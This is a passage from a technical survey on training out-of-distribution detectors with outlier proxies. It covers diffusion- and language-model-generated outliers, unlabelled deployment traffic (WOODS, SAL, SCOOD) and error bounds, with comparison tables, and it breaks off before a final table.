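The constant $t$ is 0.1. Photographs and class names now share one space, so a point in it can be used to prompt the image generator. The method adds noise to the photograph vectors whose nearest neighbours are farthest away, as NPOS does with a detector's own features. It rescales each new vector to the length of the original $T(y)$ and puts it in the prompt in place of the class name. For the class "jellyfish", the result might be an image with some of a jellyfish's shape or texture but no recognisable animal.

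Du and colleagues generated 1,000 such images for each of 100 classes. They then trained a new classifier with the loss from VOS, replacing the virtual outliers with the generated images, and used the binary discriminator in that loss as the detector.

People can inspect these outliers, but they can't inspect feature vectors. Inspection showed that adding more noise moved the images further from the original class. Images with too much noise became far OOD and were less useful for training. Blending the vectors of two class names often produced images that were still ID.

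A successor, *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), replaces random noise with a directed search. It changes each photograph's vector in small steps that raise the classification loss and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. The vectors that need the fewest steps are closest to a boundary between classes. BOOD moves these vectors across the boundary, continues for a few more steps, and decodes the results with Stable Diffusion.

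The comparison below uses figures from Liao and colleagues, who took the earlier methods' results from the Dream-OOD paper. FPR95 treats ID inputs as positive, so it is the percentage of outliers missed. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet-100, average | ImageNet-100, textures | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.08 | 65.80 | 80.15 | 87.35 |
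| Nearest-neighbour distance, no outliers | 41.38 | 12.92 | 74.25 | 81.12 |
| GAN method of 2017 | 85.42 | 91.00 | 87.36 | 89.45 |
| VOS | 49.02 | 66.10 | 73.98 | 78.50 |
| NPOS | 44.00 | 8.98 | 46.68 | 11.14 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76 | 53.99 | 40.31 | 58.75 |
| BOOD | 35.37 | 51.88 | 10.67 | 5.42 |

Generated images helped a lot on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD beat a nearest-neighbour score that needs no outliers by less than three points, and both image generators did badly on textures. The GAN method was the worst in every column and also lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.64% to 79.52%.

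BOOD searches for the boundary between two classes, which is not the boundary of the ID data. A vector pushed from "cat" across to "dog" might therefore decode to a dog, and the additional steps could take it further into the dog class. The method evidently works well on CIFAR-100 despite this, but the problem may limit it elsewhere.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object to changing the instruction because a small change there can have a large and unpredictable effect on the image. They instead use an ordinary class prompt and, at each denoising step, nudge the image in the direction that raises either the ID classifier's energy or the image's distance from ID features. Small nudges leave the image too close to the ID data and large ones make it too easy to reject, so they combine images from 25 settings.

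### Asking a language model for outliers

Prompting is more useful for text, because a developer can describe a kind of text and have a language model write it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

They used two ID datasets in their main tests. One was Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites, which a classifier had to label as toxic or not. The other was part of BeaverTails, a set of prompts and chatbot responses, where the classifier had to recognise responses that encouraged non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating.

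The researchers generated far OOD texts, such as mathematics problems, in two stages. The first prompt asked for ten varied problems on topics from arithmetic to probability. The second gave the model five of these and asked for new ones in the same form, with worked solutions. Near OOD texts needed only one stage, because ID texts could serve as examples. To get film reviews, for instance, the prompt included reader comments labelled positive or negative and asked for reviews with matching sentiments. The researchers then removed texts that were invalid, repetitive, poor, or unusually long or short.

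The detector was a smaller language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to choose among the two ID classes and a third class, "neutral", for outliers. Alternatively, a developer can add a binary output $\sigma(w^{\top}\phi(x))$ to an existing classifier with features $\phi(x)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. This output estimates the probability that a text is OOD, and the developer can train it without changing the classifier's own predictions.

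Abbas and colleagues compared this with four scores from a classifier trained on ID texts alone: softmax, energy, and two variants of energy, ReAct and DICE. They also trained a detector on real outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers, which they call the ideal case. The table shows the percentage of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts:

| ID data | Outliers | Best of the four scores | Generated proxies | Original outliers |
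|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Mathematics problems (far) | 96.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems (far) | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (near) | 61.89 | 10.16 | 0.06 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen, statements about minorities (near) | 83.83 | 12.66 | 4.79 |
| BeaverTails | Mathematics problems (far) | 24.49 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| BeaverTails | Programming problems (far) | 34.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
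| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.71 | 55.78 | 22.00 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech (near) | 91.67 | 66.38 | 50.56 |

The scores did very badly, even on mathematics. The softmax score's AUROC for detecting mathematics problems among news comments was 41.11%, which is below chance. For far OOD texts, generated proxies worked as well as original ones. (The 0.23% in the fifth row is three problems out of 1,319.) For near OOD texts, generated proxies were clearly worse than original ones but much better than any score.

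These results don't show that the detector can handle unknown outliers, because Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each test set, describing its subject and sometimes its layout. The prompt for mathematics even asked for the final answer after four hash signs, as in the real dataset. Developers using this method don't have to collect outliers, but they must still know what the outliers will look like.

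One experiment tested more general detection by training a detector on generated mathematics problems and ToxiGen-style statements, but no code. The detector missed none of the real programming problems. This is encouraging, but code probably resembles mathematics problems more than it resembles reader comments.

The third label also reduced accuracy on the ID task, from 83.54% to 68.91% on BeaverTails with sexual content, drugs and weapons as outliers. The paper understates this drop by calling it slight. The separate binary detector avoids the problem. On Civil Comments, it left accuracy at 92.04% and missed 8.13% of film reviews and 14.47% of ToxiGen statements, about the same as the three-label version. Using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the generator raised these miss rates to 13.62% and 18.82%.

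### Reward models and selective classification

Abbas and colleagues also applied the method to Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model. Reward models score a chatbot's responses during training as a substitute for human ratings. Starling-RM-7B-alpha gave the better of two responses the higher score 98% of the time for ordinary chat but only 58% of the time for reasoning tasks. Its scores on mathematics and code could therefore train a chatbot to give worse responses.

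One paper adds a single layer to the final features of a frozen reward model and trains it to separate chat (ID) from reasoning (OOD). The layer classified 94.8% of test inputs correctly when trained on generated reasoning tasks, compared with 95.2% when trained on original ones. A developer could use it to discard reward scores for inputs outside the model's area of competence. The paper gives no score-based baseline for this task, so it isn't clear how much the proxies contributed.

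In selective classification, a system declines to answer some inputs in order to make fewer errors on the rest. The test mixed ID texts with near outliers and removed those that looked most OOD. With ToxiGen as the outliers and 80% of texts remaining, the detector trained on generated proxies had removed 60% of the outliers, compared with 34% for DICE. The area under the curve of error rate against the share of texts kept, for which lower is better, was:

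| ID data and outliers | Softmax | Energy | DICE | Generated proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, ToxiGen | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Civil Comments, film reviews | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
| BeaverTails, sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.155 |

Softmax did best on both BeaverTails tests, even though in the first it had removed only 27% of the outliers at the 80% mark, against 44% for the trained detector. Abbas and colleagues explain that softmax mistakenly removed many ID texts with low confidence. Removing them was hardly a mistake for this purpose, since they are the texts the classifier is most likely to get wrong. A detector that only separates ID from OOD isn't designed to remove them.

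A missed outlier does not always cause an error. Of the 86 ToxiGen statements that the three-label detector classified as toxic instead of OOD, 77 were actually toxic.

### Generated against real

Diffusion models may leave faint regularities in an image's texture, and language models tend to favour certain phrases. If all the stand-in outliers carry such traces and the in-distribution samples do not, a network can lower its loss by learning to recognise generated inputs. This does not help it detect real outliers, which lack these traces.

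Suppose 99% of proxies and 1% of ID images show a visible trace, and the trace is independent of the content within each set. The ratio of ID density to proxy density is then a trace factor times a content factor. For an image without the trace, the trace factor is 0.99/0.01 = 99. If a real outlier lacks the trace and its content is ten times as common among the proxies as among the ID images, its density ratio is 99/10 = 9.9. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of proxies and ID images would give it a 91% probability of being ID.

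A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept this outlier. But the factor of 99 is the same for every image without the trace, so an ideal discriminator would still rank these images correctly by content, and a threshold set on real ID images would still work.

The network may never learn what the images show, because recognising the trace alone can reduce its cross-entropy from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.056. That is 92% of the largest possible reduction. Learning the content could then reduce the cross-entropy by at most another 0.056, and if the trace were perfectly reliable, it could not reduce it at all.

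The published results rule out the possibility that these detectors recognise only generated inputs. Such a detector would have an AUROC of about 50% on test sets of only real inputs, but Dream-OOD averages 92.0% on ImageNet-100 with real photographs. People wrote the mathematics problems, programming problems and film reviews that Abbas and colleagues used in their tests, and the detectors missed few of them.

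Some results nevertheless suggest that classifiers rely partly on signs that an image was generated. Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100. Real photographs of other classes usually make good stand-in outliers, but training with these generated images gave an AUROC of 87.84%, lower than the 89.46% of the energy score without any stand-ins. The images may have been too easy to recognise as generated, or too far from the ID data. On CIFAR-100, images generated from other class names raised AUROC from the energy score's 77.07% to 85.87%. The results may differ because shrinking an image to CIFAR's 32 pixels a side would remove most fine traces of generation, but this is only a guess.

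Abbas and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting sexual content, drugs and weapons in BeaverTails to the similarity between the ID and OOD texts. But the similarity was the same for the detector trained on original outliers, which missed 22% of the OOD texts, while the one trained on generated proxies missed 56%. The second detector may have relied on Llama 3's style, which would not separate the test texts because both groups came from BeaverTails. Llama 3's texts may also have covered the topics poorly.

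ToxiGen has the opposite problem, because its statements are themselves machine-generated. A detector could flag some of them only because they are machine-written and the comments are human-written, so success on ToxiGen is weaker evidence than success on film reviews.

A direct check would be to ask Llama 3 for ordinary news comments and count how many the detector flags. If it flags most of them, it has learned to recognise text generated by Llama 3.

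### Making the trace uninformative

The same check suggests that generating ID samples with the same model could be a remedy. Du and colleagues already have a method for this, called Dream-ID. It starts from photographs with close neighbours, adds only a little noise to their vectors, and decodes them as before. They used the images to improve classification rather than to train the detector, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 87.28% to 88.46%.

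The effect on detection would depend on how the developer used these images. If the ID set contained both real and generated images while all the proxies were generated, the network would have to learn content to separate the generated ID images from the proxies, but it could still accept every image that lacked the generator's trace. If the developer instead used only generated images for both ID examples and proxies in the detector's loss, the trace would not help distinguish them, and real photographs could still train the classifier. The detector would then have to transfer what it learned from generated images to real ones.

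Making outliers by altering ID images, instead of generating new images from a prompt, removes differences unrelated to class. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to change what an ID image shows while keeping features irrelevant to its class. The paper reports an AUROC of 88% on near OOD images, about 6% better than the methods it compared. The altered images can still contain traces of the diffusion model, so the ID images should go through the same process without a change of subject.

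Editing can also introduce a new cue. *FodFoM* (2024) adds stand-in outliers made from in-distribution photographs by blurring out the known object and keeping the background. This teaches the classifier not to rely on the background, but the classifier might also learn to reject images with blurred patches.

Filtering helps with obvious cues. Removing unusually long or short texts, as Abbas and colleagues did, prevents a detector from relying on extreme lengths. But filtering can't remove a style found in everything a model writes.

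Kong and Ramanan's selection step offers some protection even if generated samples still carry a recognisable trace. A discriminator that recognised only generated samples would do badly on real validation outliers, so the step would select a better version. In their experiments, the validation outliers could come from a different dataset than the test outliers. A small set of real outliers may therefore be worth collecting even when all the training outliers are generated.

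## Outliers drawn from unlabelled deployment data

Once a model is in use, its own traffic contains the outliers that a developer would most like to train on. Saving this traffic costs little and requires no guess about what the outliers will look like. But nobody has labelled it, and most of it is usually ID. If outliers make up a share $\pi$ of the traffic, its density is

$$p_{\text{wild}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p(x \mid \text{in}) + \pi\,p(x \mid \text{out})$$

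where $p(x \mid \text{out})$ is now the density of the real outliers.

### Why ID inputs in the traffic don't spoil the ranking

Suppose the developer labels all the traffic "out" and trains a discriminator to separate it from known ID samples. With $r(x) = p(x \mid \text{in})/p(x \mid \text{out})$, the discriminator estimates the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p_{\text{wild}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{(1-\pi)\,r(x) + \pi}$$

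Its derivative with respect to $r$ is $\pi/((1-\pi)r + \pi)^2$, which is positive for any $\pi$ above zero. With unlimited data, the discriminator therefore ranks inputs exactly as one trained on pure outliers would. Marandon and colleagues relied on this when they trained a classifier to separate handwritten 4s from a mixture of 4s and 9s.

However, the classifier's outputs differ very little when outliers are rare. With equal numbers of ID samples and traffic inputs, the best output is $r/((2-\pi)r + \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of traffic that is outliers and $r$ is the input's density among ID samples divided by its density among outliers. If $\pi$ is 1%, an input that is certainly ID gets 50.3%, and an input ten times as common among outliers as among ID samples gets 47.8%. With pure outliers in place of traffic, they would get 100% and 9.1%.

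Learning such small differences barely reduces the loss. Even if outliers never overlap with ID inputs, perfect detection at $\pi = 1\%$ lowers the cross-entropy only from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.690. Memorising which training images came from the traffic would lower it to zero.

Rare outliers also require much more data. Let $A$ be the share of inputs that a detector accepts. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

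$$A_{\text{out}} = \frac{A_{\text{wild}} - (1-\pi)A_{\text{in}}}{\pi}$$

so any error in measuring $A_{\text{wild}}$ becomes $1/\pi$ times larger in the estimate for outliers. At $\pi = 1\%$, an error of 0.1 percentage points becomes 10 points. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, outliers that are ten times rarer require about a hundred times as much data.

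### WOODS: a limit on false alarms

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) turns the same formula into a training method called WOODS. It trains the detector to accept as little traffic as possible while flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of known ID samples and keeping the classification loss below a limit.

For example, 1,000 traffic inputs with $\pi = 10\%$ contain 900 ID inputs and 100 outliers. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the detector must accept at least about 855 of the ID inputs. The total accepted can fall to 855 only if the detector rejects every outlier.

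WOODS scores each input by the energy of the classifier's logits and replaces the count of accepted inputs with a smooth function of that energy. Each broken condition adds a penalty to the loss. After each pass through the data, WOODS adjusts the penalties, making them grow faster for any condition still broken by more than a set tolerance.

For a two-class problem, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the loss on outliers exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a sampling error divided by $\pi$. This error shrinks with more data only if the family of networks isn't too flexible. They acknowledge that deep networks can fit random labels, but conjecture that requiring the network to classify well too limits this flexibility.

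One experiment used a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and random web photographs, and tested on other photographs from the same web collection. OE and the energy loss treated the whole mixture as outliers. The table shows FPR95, which here is the percentage of outliers missed.

| Share of outliers in the traffic | OE | Energy loss | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 64.2 | 55.5 |
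| 20% | 65.4 | 56.1 | 49.9 |
| 50% | 53.7 | 48.1 | 45.0 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |

All three methods got worse as outliers became rarer. The conditions in WOODS helped only when the traffic contained ID images. The researchers used a clean sample of the outliers for validation, which a developer with only unlabelled traffic would not have.

### SAL: filter first, then train

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead try to identify the outliers in the unlabelled deployment data before training on them. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), starts with an ordinary classifier trained on labelled ID data.

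For each input, SAL computes the gradient of the classification loss, a vector that shows how the loss would change with each weight in a late layer of the network. It averages the gradients of the labelled ID samples to get a reference. Traffic inputs have no labels, so SAL uses the classifier's prediction as the label. It then subtracts the reference from each gradient to get a vector $g_i$.

Next, SAL finds the direction $v$ along which these vectors are longest overall, known as the top singular vector, and scores each input by its squared length in that direction:

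$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i (u \cdot g_i)^2, \qquad \tau_i = (v \cdot g_i)^2$$

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with ID inputs within 0.1 of the origin and outliers near (3, 4). The direction is then close to (0.6, 0.8), so outliers score about 25 and ID inputs at most 0.01. SAL sets a cut-off above the scores of, for example, 95% of labelled ID samples, and treats traffic inputs that score higher as candidate outliers. It then trains a discriminator on the classifier's features to separate labelled ID samples from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

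The filter tends to pass outliers as ID when the classifier confidently mislabels them, because their gradients are small. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted class's logit is that class's probability minus one. If the classifier calls an apple a frog with 94% probability, this derivative is only −0.06, and the gradients of all the weights are computed from such logit derivatives.

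The discriminator can still learn to detect such outliers if they share features with the candidates. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the filter score used alone as a detector missed 16.9% of outliers on average, while the trained discriminator missed 0.7%.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-100, with outliers making up 10% of the traffic. The test outliers were new images from the same dataset as the outliers in the traffic. ASH, which reshapes the network's activations before computing a score, was the best of the methods that don't use the traffic. The second version of WOODS, which Du and colleagues list as "WOODS", replaces the energy with a small network on the classifier's features.

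| Method | FPR95, average of five sets | FPR95, scenes | FPR95, textures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH, no traffic | 42.8% | 68.4% | 40.9% | 76.0% |
| OE on all the traffic | 18.9% | 60.2% | 27.9% | 71.7% |
| WOODS, energy | 11.5% | 37.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| WOODS, small network | 7.8% | 29.6% | 9.1% | 75.2% |
| SAL | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 73.7% |

OE did well here even though nine tenths of its supposed outliers were ID images, as the mixture argument suggests. SAL did much better, but it still had difficulty with near outliers. When CIFAR-10 was the ID data and both the traffic and the test included CIFAR-100 images, SAL missed 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 38.9% for WOODS.

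### What SAL's error bounds require

Du and colleagues prove bounds for the filter and the discriminator, each of which holds with about 90% probability. The share of ID inputs that the filter wrongly selects is at most a multiple of the lowest loss a classifier could reach on ID data, plus terms that shrink with more data. The share of outliers it misses has a similar bound, whose main term vanishes if the traffic's average gradient differs enough from that of the ID data. The discriminator's loss approaches the best achievable loss if both filtering errors are small and the outliers keep the same distribution.

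The average gradients must differ by at least $1.011\sqrt{\pi}$, plus a term that depends on the lowest ID loss. The actual difference, by the mixture formula, is $\pi$ times the difference between the average outlier gradient and the average ID gradient, so it shrinks faster than the requirement as outliers become rarer. With textures as the outliers and $\pi = 50\%$, the researchers measured a difference of 2.49 against a requirement of 0.71, assuming that the lowest ID loss is zero.

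The bounds also require many more samples than the model has weights. Neural networks usually have more weights than training images, so the theorems explain why the method could work but don't predict the error rates in the table.

### When the filter selects ID inputs

A filter with a low error rate can still select many ID inputs, because there are so many of them in the traffic. Du and colleagues report the filter's errors for CIFAR-100 with textures as the outliers. The fourth column follows from the first three:

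| Outliers in the traffic | Outliers the filter missed | ID inputs it selected | ID share of the candidates | Final FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.73% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.64% |

At $\pi = 5\%$, nearly half the candidates were ID images, but the final result hardly changed. If the filter's error rates stayed the same at $\pi = 1\%$, about five sixths of the candidates would be ID images.

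These ID images do more harm than a random sample would, because the filter selects the ones that the classifier scores as unusual. At $\pi = 5\%$, such images are about 16 times as concentrated among the candidates as in the ID data. An ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of images from the two sets would then give them only about a 6% probability of being ID, compared with about 46% at $\pi = 50\%$.

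FPR95 may hide this problem. Its threshold already rejects 5% of ID images, and the filter wrongly selected less than 5%, so the rejected images could be mostly those the filter selected. In a medical system, these might be images of patients with an uncommon form of a known disease. A developer could check by looking at which ID inputs the detector flags.

### Known objects from another source

The mixture argument assumes that ID inputs in the traffic follow the same distribution as the labelled ID data. This assumption fails if, for example, users switch to a new camera. Photos of dogs taken with the new camera are then common in the traffic but rare in the labelled data, so a discriminator will learn to flag them.

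Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built the SCOOD benchmark around this problem in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Standard tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID data count every Tiny ImageNet image as an outlier, although about 15% of them show CIFAR-10 classes, including several breeds of dog. SCOOD counts these images as ID. With this change, the FPR95 of three earlier methods rose from 0.01–1.56% to 50.6–68.6%.

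A detector that recognises only the source of an image would produce a similar result. Suppose each test set has 10,000 images and 1,500 of the Tiny ImageNet images now count as ID. To accept 95% of all 11,500 ID images, a detector that accepts the original 10,000 must also accept 925 of the 1,500, or 62%. If it can't distinguish these from the other Tiny ImageNet images, it also accepts 62% of the outliers.

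SCOOD also provides Tiny ImageNet training images as unlabelled data. Some of these show dogs, a class the classifier is meant to recognise, and plain OE trains it to be unsure about them. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues group labelled and unlabelled images by their features. If labelled images of one class make up a large enough share of a group, they assign the group's unlabelled images to that class. The remaining unlabelled images serve as stand-in outliers.

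In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead sort each unlabelled image by its energy. An image joins its predicted class if it looks more familiar than 90% of the labelled images. On CIFAR-10, it becomes a proxy if it looks less familiar than 70% of the labelled images. The method leaves out the images in between. A further loss pulls the features of each class together and away from those of the proxies. The method then retrains the classifier on the final selection.

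| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no unlabelled data | 50.0% | 81.7% |
| OE on all the unlabelled data | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| Grouping by features | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ET-OOD, a later grouping method | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| Sorting by energy | 13.1% | 60.4% |

Performance depended on leaving out the uncertain images and on the thresholds. FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 20.5% when the uncertain images were included. With the thresholds set so that images only had to look more familiar than 60% of the labelled ones to join a class, and the proxy cut-off was at the 10th percentile, FPR95 rose to 85.3%.

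The final selection still contained many errors. Peng and colleagues report that 80% of the images added to known classes were correct, compared with 14% for ET-OOD, and that 92.9% of the proxies were real outliers. Their counts imply that the 100,000 unlabelled images included roughly 10,800 ID images. Their method added about 1,900 of these to known classes but used about 6,400 as outliers. ET-OOD's proxies were 89.8% real outliers, barely more than the roughly 89% in the unfiltered set, so its large gain over OE probably came mostly from other parts of its training.

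### Outliers that change after collection

Saved traffic shows only the outliers that have already arrived. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS on CIFAR-100 with the same outliers in the traffic and the test, and again with only random photographs as the outliers in the traffic. Outliers made up 10% of the traffic both times, and the table gives FPR95:

| Test outliers | Energy score, no traffic | WOODS, same outliers in traffic | WOODS, random photographs in traffic |
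|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average of all five sets | 72.1% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

Most of the improvement disappeared when the outliers changed. OE trained on traffic containing random photographs missed an average of 73.6% of outliers, no better than the energy score. SAL also got worse on CIFAR-10, where its average miss rate rose from 0.7% to 7.5%. The best method that didn't use traffic missed 10.3%.

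Shah tested WOODS on apple leaves, using a mixture of about 1,500 leaf photographs and 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. WOODS's AUROC on flowers was 76.2%, below both the energy loss (95.2%) and the separate yes-or-no outputs trained without outliers (79.4%). At first, one penalty grew until it dominated the loss, and validation accuracy collapsed. To stabilise training, Shah had to cap the penalties, slow their growth and allow more false alarms.

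A developer can keep collecting traffic and retrain when the outliers change. But the first examples of a new kind of outlier will be rare, and the discriminator learns most slowly from rare ones.

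## When the proxies differ from the real outliers

Training on outlier proxies works only if whatever separates the proxies from the in-distribution data also separates the real outliers from it. This condition can fail in three ways.

A coverage gap occurs when real outliers fall in regions that contain no proxies. The training loss doesn't constrain the detector in those regions, so its output depends on how the network extrapolates.

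A shortcut is a difference between the ID data and the proxies that is unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar, such as resolution, compression, the source of the images or the traces that image generators leave. A detector that relies on a shortcut will accept real outliers that don't differ from the ID data in that way.

Near outliers resemble the ID data more closely than any proxy does. The detector's boundary lies somewhere between the ID data and the proxies, so near outliers may fall on the ID side. For example, a detector trained to tell cats from chairs may well classify a lynx as ID.

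A coverage gap can do more damage than near outliers. In the earlier one-dimensional example, ID inputs lie around 0 and proxies around 4. The classifier ranks outliers around −4 as more typical of the ID data than the ID inputs themselves, so no cut-off helps. For outliers around 1.5, its ranking is still the best possible. The default cut-off catches only 31% of them, but even an ideal detector that flagged 5% of ID inputs would catch only 44%. Near outliers can do more damage with images, because they may differ from the ID data in ways the proxies don't.

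### What training data can't settle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study when a detector can succeed with only ID training data. They call the problem learnable if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its family of models can reach, no matter which of the permitted outliers appear. They prove that no algorithm can achieve this in general, for example when ID data and outliers can overlap.

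Suppose a blurred photograph could show either a dog or a wolf. If dogs are in-distribution (ID), the best decision depends on how often wolves produce such photographs, which can't be learned from any number of dog photographs. The positive results require restrictions, such as a finite set of possible inputs, no overlap between ID and OOD inputs, and a rich enough family of models. Digital images form a finite set, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so finiteness alone guarantees little for any realistic amount of data.

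Proxies add information only about the regions of input space they cover. Two deployments could have the same in-distribution data and proxies but different real outliers, and training would produce the same detector for both. Guaranteeing the detector's performance on real outliers therefore requires an assumption about how they relate to the proxies.

Training on proxies that differ from the real outliers can help or harm detection. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) measure the effect as relative scoring bias, the difference between the shares of anomalies that two detectors catch at the same false-alarm rate. If a detector trained without anomalies catches 60% and one trained with them catches 50%, the bias is −10 percentage points. They show how many samples it takes to estimate the bias, and they find both positive and negative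 cases.

### A bound with a term for mismatch

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, bound the error of a detector trained on proxies. Let $h$ be a detector that outputs 1 for ID and 0 for OOD, and let $H$ be the set of detectors that the network can represent. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $M$ training samples,

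$$\text{error}(h) \le \hat\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \epsilon(h, h^*_{\text{aux}}) + \sup_{h' \in H^*_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon_{\text{test}}(h', h^*_{\text{ood}}) + R_m(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

Here $H^*_{\text{aux}}$ contains every detector with the lowest possible error on the full distribution of ID data and proxies, and $h^*_{\text{aux}}$ is one of them. The detector $h^*_{\text{ood}}$ has the lowest possible error on the mixture of ID data and real outliers encountered in deployment.

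| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\hat\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ | Error on the training samples |
| $\epsilon(h, h^*_{\text{aux}})$ | Disagreement between $h$ and an ideal detector for the proxies, weighted by the difference between the test and training densities |
| $\sup \epsilon_{\text{test}}(h', h^*_{\text{ood}})$ | Distribution shift: the largest disagreement in use between a detector that is ideal for the proxies and one that is ideal for the real outliers |
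| $R_m(H)$ | Complexity: how well detectors in $H$ can fit random labels |
| $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2M}$ | Sampling error, about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 samples and $\delta = 5\%$ |
| $\beta$ | Four times the lowest error that any detector in $H$ can reach in use |

If $H$ can represent any detector and ID data never overlap with outliers, a detector can be perfect on the proxies and wrong about every real outlier outside the region the proxies cover. The distribution-shift term then equals the share of test inputs that are uncovered outliers. If half the test inputs are outliers and the proxies cover 30% of them, the term is 35%. Raising that coverage to 50% would lower the term to 25%.

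Yao and colleagues conclude that more diverse proxies improve detection, but their theorem shows only that the upper bound on the error does not rise. The bound could fall from 35% to 25% while the actual error rose from 5% to 10%. Under the theorem's definition, one set of proxies is more diverse than another only if it contains all of the other's classes and some new ones. Fruit and furniture together are more diverse than fruit alone, but the definition can't be used to compare fruit with furniture.

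The proof also makes two demanding assumptions, that the proxies are a subset of the real outliers and that $H$ contains a detector that is ideal for both. Yao and colleagues justify the second assumption by letting $H$ contain networks that can approximate any function. But such networks can fit any labels on any finite sample, so the complexity term stays large however much data the developer collects, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A less flexible $H$ may not contain the required detector. For instance, a linear detector that works with proxies on one side of the ID data can stop working when the developer adds proxies on the other side.

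In this framework, a shortcut is a kind of coverage gap. If every proxy has a compression artefact that real outliers lack, the proxies cover none of the real outliers, even if both show the same subjects. Adding proxies that show a thousand new subjects but have the same artefact would not change the distribution-shift term.

### Variety in practice

The experiments support using varied proxies more strongly than the theorem does. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Yao and colleagues used shrunken ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes as proxies. Cutting the number of photographs to a tenth while keeping all the classes hardly affected detection. When they drew that smaller number of photographs from only 100 classes, every method they tested did clearly worse. This separates variety from quantity more cleanly than Hendrycks and colleagues' test with CIFAR-100 classes did.

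Still, many classes don't guarantee coverage. In a larger test, Yao and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data and the other 800 as proxies. FPR95 here is the percentage of outliers missed:

| Method | FPR95, near OOD | FPR95, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax | 70.35% | 54.51% |
| OE | 59.12% | 54.95% |
| MixOE, blending ID images with proxies | 68.43% | 50.51% |
| diverseMix, blending proxies with each other | 59.81% | 48.58% |

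OE helped with near outliers, which came from ImageNet-like collections. On the far group of textures, plants, animals and assorted web photographs, it improved the overall ranking, raising AUROC from 88.81% to 90.51%, but did not reduce misses at this threshold.

### Training on one kind of outlier and testing on another

In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) evaluated detectors with three datasets: an ID set, a set of outliers for training or tuning the detector, and a different set of outliers for testing it. Earlier evaluations often used only two datasets, so a detector could be trained or tuned on the same set of outliers used to test it. Shafaei et al. found that existing methods had low accuracy on realistic images under the stricter test, contrary to earlier published results.

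An experiment by Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, shows how much can depend on the choice of proxies. They trained one discriminator with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the proxies, and another with the roles reversed. For comparison, they used the same proxies to train a Dirichlet prior network (DPN), a classifier that learns to give every known class a low logit on outliers. The table shows AUROC:

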